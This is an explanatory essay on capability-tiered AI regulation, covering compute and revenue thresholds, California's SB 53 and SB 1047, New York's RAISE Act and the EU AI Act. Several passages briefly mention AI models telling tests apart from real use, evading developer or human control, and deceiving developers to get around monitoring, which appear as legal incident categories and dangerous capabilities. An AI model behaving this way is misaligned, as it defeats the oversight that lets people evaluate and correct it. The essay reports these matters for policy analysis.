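# Tiered AI regulation by capability and the legal definition of AGI

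## The parts of a tiered AI law

Tiered AI regulation imposes heavier duties as an AI system, or the company behind it, passes set thresholds. A tier is a legal class of models, uses or developers that carries its own duties. A trigger is the fact that puts something into that class, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has tiers of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted on frontier models, roughly the most capable general models of their time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would let the US government block dangerous models. A few proposals go further and ban whatever falls in the top tier.

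### How developers build and test a general model

A general-purpose model can write, translate, code and answer questions without a separate program for each job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, a set of connected units that each do simple calculations. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

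Further training, called post-training, prepares this base model for use. It includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and deploys the resulting system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system. Companies also deploy models internally, and outsiders know little about that use.

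Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The best-known legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months. Some proposals also limit FLOP per second, which measures how fast the operations are performed rather than their total number.

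People test a finished model to find out what it can do. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks or questions that yields a score. An evaluation is any structured test of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of having novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

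### Six parts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, is a convenient example because it had few mechanisms. Most tiered schemes contain the same parts in some form.

The first part of a tiered AI law is the thing its rules attach to, which may be a use, a model or a developer. The choice matters because an employer can screen job applicants with AI without ever having trained a model, and a company that trains very large models may not know who uses them for screening. The executive order attached to developers through their models, which it called "dual-use foundation models". Aspen Digital, in a handbook on legal definitions of AI, observes that related terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk system" often determine whom a law covers more than the definition of AI does.

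The next part is the trigger, which determines when the tier's duties apply. For the order's reporting duties, the trigger was training compute above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a developer had to notify the government before development, report who owned and held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

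A tiered law needs someone to classify each model and someone to update the trigger. Under a bare compute threshold, a developer can classify its own model by calculating the compute used. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model for the upper tier, and a developer whose model is placed there on compute alone can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). In the US, Biden gave the Department of Commerce the power to change the trigger and told it to update the technical conditions regularly.

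The last part is the penalty. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, provides for civil penalties, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. All three federal proposals include the power to stop a release, which is a much stronger sanction for a company whose income depends on its next model.

### Four kinds of trigger

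Some triggers depend on **intended use**. The European Union bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people and regulates a list of "high-risk" uses, regardless of the underlying model's size.

Others are based on **inputs**, the resources used to make a model. The executive order's 10²⁶ threshold for training compute is the standard example. Legislators can also count a model's parameters (roughly, its weights) or measure the size of its training data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats compute as the best of these measures because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate.

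A law can instead use a **measured capability** as the trigger. The AI Act's upper tier for general models is based on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act's preamble defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). That standard rises as the best models improve. A trigger can also be a specific capability with a fixed threshold. Several developers have published policies that require set safeguards if a model can help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

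Finally, a trigger can be **company size**. SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Aspen Digital points to an older, similar threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which classifies platforms with at least 45 million monthly users as "very large".

The Institute for Law & AI paper also raises the possibility of a trigger based on what regulators do not yet know. American chemicals law already has one. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances in past or present manufacture, and any substance not on it counts as "new" and needs a licence. Under a similar rule, an AI model would leave the frontier tier once regulators understood it. But someone would still have to decide which models are poorly understood, probably using one of the measures above.

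California's legislators set out criteria for a workable trigger when they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions in SB 53 each year. The test should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify the result, and developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training a model whether the law will cover them. Compute and revenue meet these criteria well, but capability does not, because nobody can test a model before it exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending are more common in regulation than capability thresholds.

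*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists external verifiability as one of the advantages of compute as a metric. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, in practice, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has built an independent technical means of checking them.

### From compute to capability to risk

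A trigger has to be workable, and it also has to pick out the right models. Legislators want to limit risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Some industries limit risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". A similar rule for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Nobody can yet estimate such AI risks reliably, so regulators and developers use something easier to observe.

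Capability is the closest substitute for risk. A model cannot give useful help with an attack beyond its abilities, and many abilities can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that helps chemists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. But the same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

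Compute is in turn a proxy for capability. Over the past decade, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. This link has weakened. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of compute. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and gain abilities that came from another developer's compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. A count of training compute can include post-training but not computation at the time of use, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, finds none that attaches a duty to the latter.

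So a compute threshold is a proxy for a proxy. The Institute for Law & AI paper also raises the concern of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. A developer who wants to stay under a training threshold has a reason to shift effort to work that isn't counted.

Koessler and colleagues respond by giving each measure a separate role. Compute should act as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, capability should determine when a developer must add safeguards, and risk estimates should inform where the capability thresholds are set. Heim and Koessler likewise hold that compute alone should not determine which safeguards a model needs. This division is sensible, but it depends heavily on the filter. If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, nobody is obliged to run the capability tests that would have caught it, unless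 the law requires them on some other basis.

### Catching too much or too little

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers models or companies that legislators had no good reason to burden, and under-inclusive when it misses ones they meant to cover. Both complaints appeared in the debate over compute thresholds in late 2026. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models, at roughly 10²⁷, and could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

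Within the week, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often much less. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) reports the disclosure, and the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the total includes post-training. Because McCandlish wrote "most", the largest Claude models may have used more. Still, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some models that were at the frontier when they came out, and for those models Sacks's hundredfold gap shrinks to less than tenfold.

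Capability triggers can also miss dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Biden's order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, which was one way to address this problem.

Drafters can combine triggers to err towards covering too many models or too few. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a clear example. The version the state senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, *or* any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second trigger extended the bill to future models that would need less computation to perform as well. In the final version, legislators dropped the performance test and covered a newly trained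 model only if it passed 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition narrowed the bill's coverage, and would have narrowed it further each year as computation became cheaper.

### Definitions in statutes and in regulations

Either error can grow over time, even if the law was well drafted at first. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and the Institute for Law & AI says the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards.

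How quickly an outdated definition can be changed depends on whether it is in a statute or a regulation. A legislature writes a statutory definition into an act. An agency writes a regulatory definition into a rule, normally under a power that a statute gives it. Statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to overturn in court, but amending them is slow. Agencies can draw on more technical expertise and move faster, although in the United States the usual process of publishing a draft rule and answering public comments takes from several months to several years.

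Many schemes use both a general standard and a numeric threshold. A legislature can put the standard in the statute and let an agency set the number. The final SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but kept the $100 million training-cost threshold in the statute. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold to keep up with the state of the art, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. In the US, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Congress can still let an agency define "frontier model", but it is much safer to grant that power explicitly than to leave it implied.

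### AGI, superintelligence and red lines

Proposals for a ban use terms that are harder to define than "frontier model". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but researchers, companies and legislators have not agreed on a more exact definition.

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Sexton notes that the major developers increasingly describe their work as a transition towards it. Some bills define the word so broadly that it also covers AGI.

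A red line is a rule that forbids developing a kind of system, whatever safeguards the developer offers. A licensing rule instead lets developers proceed if they get approval. The MONITOR Act, one of the three federal proposals, would require this approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements on AI, separates "strict" compute thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals in the survey include a strict limit on training compute, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

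## Thresholds on training compute and company size

A developer can estimate training compute with a single multiplication, which explains much of its appeal as a legal trigger. For the kind of neural network behind most language models, the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The network uses about two to predict the next token, by multiplying its inputs by its parameters and adding up the results. The training algorithm uses about four more to work backwards through the network and calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error.

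By the formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its upper tier, but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same data, or about 83 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

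A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, however. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network runs on any one token, so the compute estimate should count only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below even the EU's threshold.

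### From the executive order to SB 1047

The figure of 10²⁶ entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The broad one covered general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model that could do these things met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

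That definition requires judgement, so the order also set an interim threshold for its reporting duties until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, with the lower figure for models trained on biological data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that exceeding 10²⁶ operations was both necessary and sufficient for a general model to come under the reporting rules.

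California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, adopted the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and attached much heavier consequences to it. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to do so led to such a harm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, observes that no research had found models above the threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3.

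The bill's drafters knew that the compute threshold would become outdated, and the two main versions dealt with this in opposite ways. The May 2024 version included an alternative test that covered models performing as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. If better algorithms had later cut the compute needed for that performance by a factor of e, the effective threshold would have fallen to 10²⁶/e. As methods improved, the law would have reached smaller training runs each year without amendment. Because the standard stayed fixed at 2024 performance, the bill would eventually have covered models that were ordinary for their time.

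Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices when training began. In 2024 a run of 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition excluded nothing at first. But if the price of 10²⁶ operations later fell to $50 million, only models trained with more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered. At $10 million the threshold would be 10²⁷.

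The cost floor also limited the state agency that would have applied the law, because the agency could change the compute threshold but not the cost floor. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ to catch more efficient models, the law would still not have covered a developer that spent $30 million on such a model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so neither version took effect.

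### The laws of California and New York

Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) records. It took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations is a frontier model. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

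According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an amendment to the bill added a $100 million revenue test alongside the existing compute test to spare smaller startups. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million and kept limited duties for developers that meet only the compute test.

New York adopted nearly the same rules, but in more steps. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. As of December 2026, the Act is not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

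The original Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). It also covered some smaller models distilled from a frontier model, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended definition of a frontier model depends only on the 10²⁶ operation count (summarised in DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

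| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Upper tier | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same, at $500 million |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The same |
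| Extra duties in the upper tier | Published safety framework with a yearly review; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition |
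| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report that gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Its safety framework must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using the model inside the company. The developer writes this framework itself, but California can penalise it for failing to comply.

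Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that is already public in similar form does not count. These figures determine what developers must assess and report, but not which developers the laws cover, so a company whose 10²⁴ FLOP model posed this risk would have no duties under either state's frontier rules.

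Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as an "incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer in California's lower tier, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must publish transparency reports and report incidents. But the civil penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. DWT lists New York's penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers. It also says the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, which California's agency lacks. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to BillTrack50.

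Neither law is entirely settled. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers both laws likely targets. California, however, is moving toward more regulation. In November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

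### What counts towards the total

The formula at the start of this section covers only pretraining. That was close enough when governments first proposed compute thresholds, because pretraining took roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. If a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and post-training makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶. Under a threshold of 10²⁶, the model is then a frontier model only if post-training counts.

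California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the first round of training plus any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or similar changes by the developer. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. The total therefore accumulates when a developer builds each version on the weights of the last. If four successive versions each take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the fourth has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model, although each round of training was well below the threshold.

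DWT's summary of New York's definition gives the same number but includes no rule for counting compute from later training. New York will probably count it the same way as California, since it rewrote its Act to match California's, and the Department of Financial Services could settle the question by rule.

The thresholds are harder to apply to a company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model. SB 1047 had a separate test for this, which covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such test. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that operations performed by another company do not count toward a startup's total. On that reading, a small firm could download a powerful model and train away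 its safeguards without having any obligations under SB 53. If the other company's operations did count, anyone who adjusted a large open model would be a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a compute threshold raises. Developers now train models partly on text that other models generate, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate that text counts toward the total. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved point, so some computation is repeated. A developer may also try an experimental method that adds nothing to the model's abilities. And if a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training compute, in which case almost any popular model would eventually pass the threshold.

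The two authors concede that these questions have answers, but they worry that states will answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in another, and that developers will choose whatever accounting keeps them just below the threshold. That incentive is probably weak today, because the largest developers already publish safety policies and the extra cost of complying with SB 53 is small compared with the cost of a training run. It would be much stronger under a law that could stop a release.

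### How efficiency gains move the line

Even with perfect accounting, a fixed number means something different each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match the performance of today's 10²⁶ model after t years is

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

The compute requirement falls to 10²⁵ FLOP when 6ᵗ equals 10, after 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example above, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would catch up in slightly less than a year if its developer used the newest methods. After two years the requirement is about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. New York's law takes effect almost exactly 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. On this estimate, a tenth of the compute would by then be enough to match a model that only just qualified as a frontier model when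 he signed.

The tenfold reduction takes 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and 12 months if it improves tenfold.

Gains measured on the largest models may also not carry over fully to smaller ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little or not at all in small training runs and more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer trying to match a 10²⁶ model with a tenth of the compute would lose some of the benefit and need more than 15 months to catch up. The drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is small compared with the range in Davidson's example, so I expect this effect to delay the developer but not prevent it from catching up.

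Sacks has made the opposite complaint, that a fixed threshold covers too much. Chips get cheaper and leading developers train larger models, so companies far behind the leaders eventually cross any fixed threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that a federal draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

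Both complaints can be true of the same threshold because they assume different purposes. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced developers should rise as they use more compute, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. SB 53 leans towards the first purpose. In the law's findings, legislators describe tracking the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, but concede that models from those companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and could require further legislation. Given the efficiency figures above, those models may pose such a risk soon.

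### The Claude figures and the two laws

In December 2026, Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so this is now a present problem rather than a forecast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also attributes the figure to him. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, which rules out the easiest way these models might still have passed the threshold under California's way of counting. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders checking a developer's classification would have made mistakes, mostly by concluding that the law applied when it did not.

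Anthropic has not published the training compute for each of its models. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, passed 10²⁶ operations and that several models in the smaller Opus line did not. If he is right, Fable alone is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and the company counts as a large one because its revenue is far above $500 million.

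But most of the duties apply only to frontier models, and an Opus model below the threshold isn't one. Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for Fable and cover it in its safety framework and its regular reports to the state on internal use. It wouldn't have to do any of this for Opus. If Opus caused a critical safety incident, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. A developer can do all of this voluntarily, and a company that already publishes safety documents for its models may well continue, though it could legally stop.

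The main exception is the whistleblower rules, which protect employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, regardless of training compute. An Anthropic employee responsible for safety incidents could therefore report such a risk from Opus and be legally protected, even though the rest of the Act did not require the company to assess that risk.

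New York's law will produce much the same split from January 2027, since DWT describe its transparency and incident reports as duties about frontier models too. The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ would still cover any Claude model between the two thresholds. The final text of SB 1047 would have left these models out, but the May 2024 text would almost certainly have covered the ones that advanced the frontier, since they could be expected to outperform a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

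A company that trained five excellent models at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because none of the models is above the threshold. Even the whistleblower rules would not apply to it.

Nesov also gives a reason to think the threshold may still be useful. If Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer methods need a third as much, then matching it still takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the US threshold is currently just below the compute needed for the strongest models and above that needed for many very good ones. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, this would not remain true for long.

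### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which the characteristics of a company, rather than those of its models, determine whether a law applies. For example, a law could cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. Everything the company develops would fall under the same regime. This approach is common in American financial and insurance law, where risky products change faster than anyone can rewrite the rules for each of them.

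Their main example of how a model-based trigger can fail is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and it performed better when it had more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company-based trigger would have covered both versions without regulators needing to know how OpenAI trained them.

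Ball and Ramakrishnan also make an argument that does not depend on compute. Some risks arise from how a company behaves, such as how it guards algorithmic secrets or whether an insider could sabotage its safety-critical systems, and these do not fit naturally into a rule about a single model. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, before there is a finished model to classify. Because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should for now mostly help the government and the public find out. For that purpose, it makes sense to watch the five to ten American companies at the frontier, including the work they never release.

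The Claude disclosure considerably strengthens the case for entity-based regulation. Under an entity-based law, Anthropic would owe the same duties for Opus as for Fable, and nobody would need to count operations. SB 53 is already partly entity-based, because its safety framework is a company-wide document and its upper tier depends on revenue. But a developer reaches that tier only by developing a frontier model, so the compute count still determines who is covered. The legislature could make the law much more entity-based by keeping the current test for who is a frontier developer and extending the duties to all of that developer's foundation models, perhaps with an exception for small ones.

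Company size is a poor guide to danger in other cases, though, most seriously when a small developer has a capable model. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 10²⁵ cost $10 million, and the efficiency estimate implies that the smaller run would achieve the same performance 15 months later. A pioneer's total spending is much higher than the cost of its final run because it also pays for researchers and failed experiments. A follower can avoid much of that spending by copying published methods or distilling a stronger model, and a firm that fine-tunes an open model spends even less. Any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary startups would also exempt these developers.

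A revenue threshold also has problems. A laboratory funded by investors could spend billions of dollars on training and sell nothing, and under SB 53 it would stay in the lower tier, where the Act's civil penalties do not apply. For a fast-growing company, the heavier duties are delayed because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If its annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2026, those duties begin in 2027.

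A revenue threshold can also cover companies that earn most of their money outside AI. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), which stops a large developer from avoiding the upper tier by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But a large retailer or carmaker with one modest AI team would also enter the upper tier if that team trained a frontier model. The compute test keeps such cases rare. A law with only a revenue test would cover every large company that trained a general model, however weak the model.

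Spending on AI is a better measure than revenue because it would include the laboratory with no sales and exclude most of the retailer's business. New York's original Act had a similar test, a $100 million threshold for spending on training compute, but the state dropped it to match California. A spending test would need accounting rules, since a company could book AI research as ordinary software development, but auditors are used to such disputes.

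A spending test will miss small developers with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim otherwise, and they leave room for rules about models and uses alongside their proposal. A legislature could cover the big spenders automatically and add any other developer whose model passes a capability test. But a small company would then learn whether the law applied to it only after it had trained its model and paid someone to test it, an uncertainty that compute thresholds avoid.

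## How the EU AI Act sorts uses and models

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for. It separately sorts general-purpose models into tiers by how capable they are, regardless of how they are used.

The Act sorts both uses and models partly for historical reasons. According to Aspen Digital's handbook by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about intended purposes. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and a model that has so many uses has no single purpose to classify. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, while national governments preferred a voluntary code. The Commission suggested heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final text is also tiered.

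### Four tiers of use

| Use tier | Example | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use a system for this | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk management, good-quality data, logs, human oversight, instructions for users, registration in an EU database | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
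| Transparency-only | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | None under the Act | |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, has applied only since 2 December 2026.

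A use is high-risk if it appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system. The Commission reviews the Annex III list every year and can amend it. Most AI falls outside these rules. An estimate from the time of the original proposal, which the European Commission still cites, put 85 percent of AI systems in the minimal tier.

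The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the law's history. The dates in the table are from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### How a model reaches the upper tier

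Placing a model in a tier first requires deciding whether it is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competent performance on a wide range of tasks, and neither is easy to measure. The European Commission (2025) therefore added an indicative test in its guidelines on the Act's scope. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By the usual formula, 10²³ FLOP would train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

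Lenhart and colleagues point out that a model built only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it used more compute than the threshold, while a model below the threshold still is if it does many different things well.

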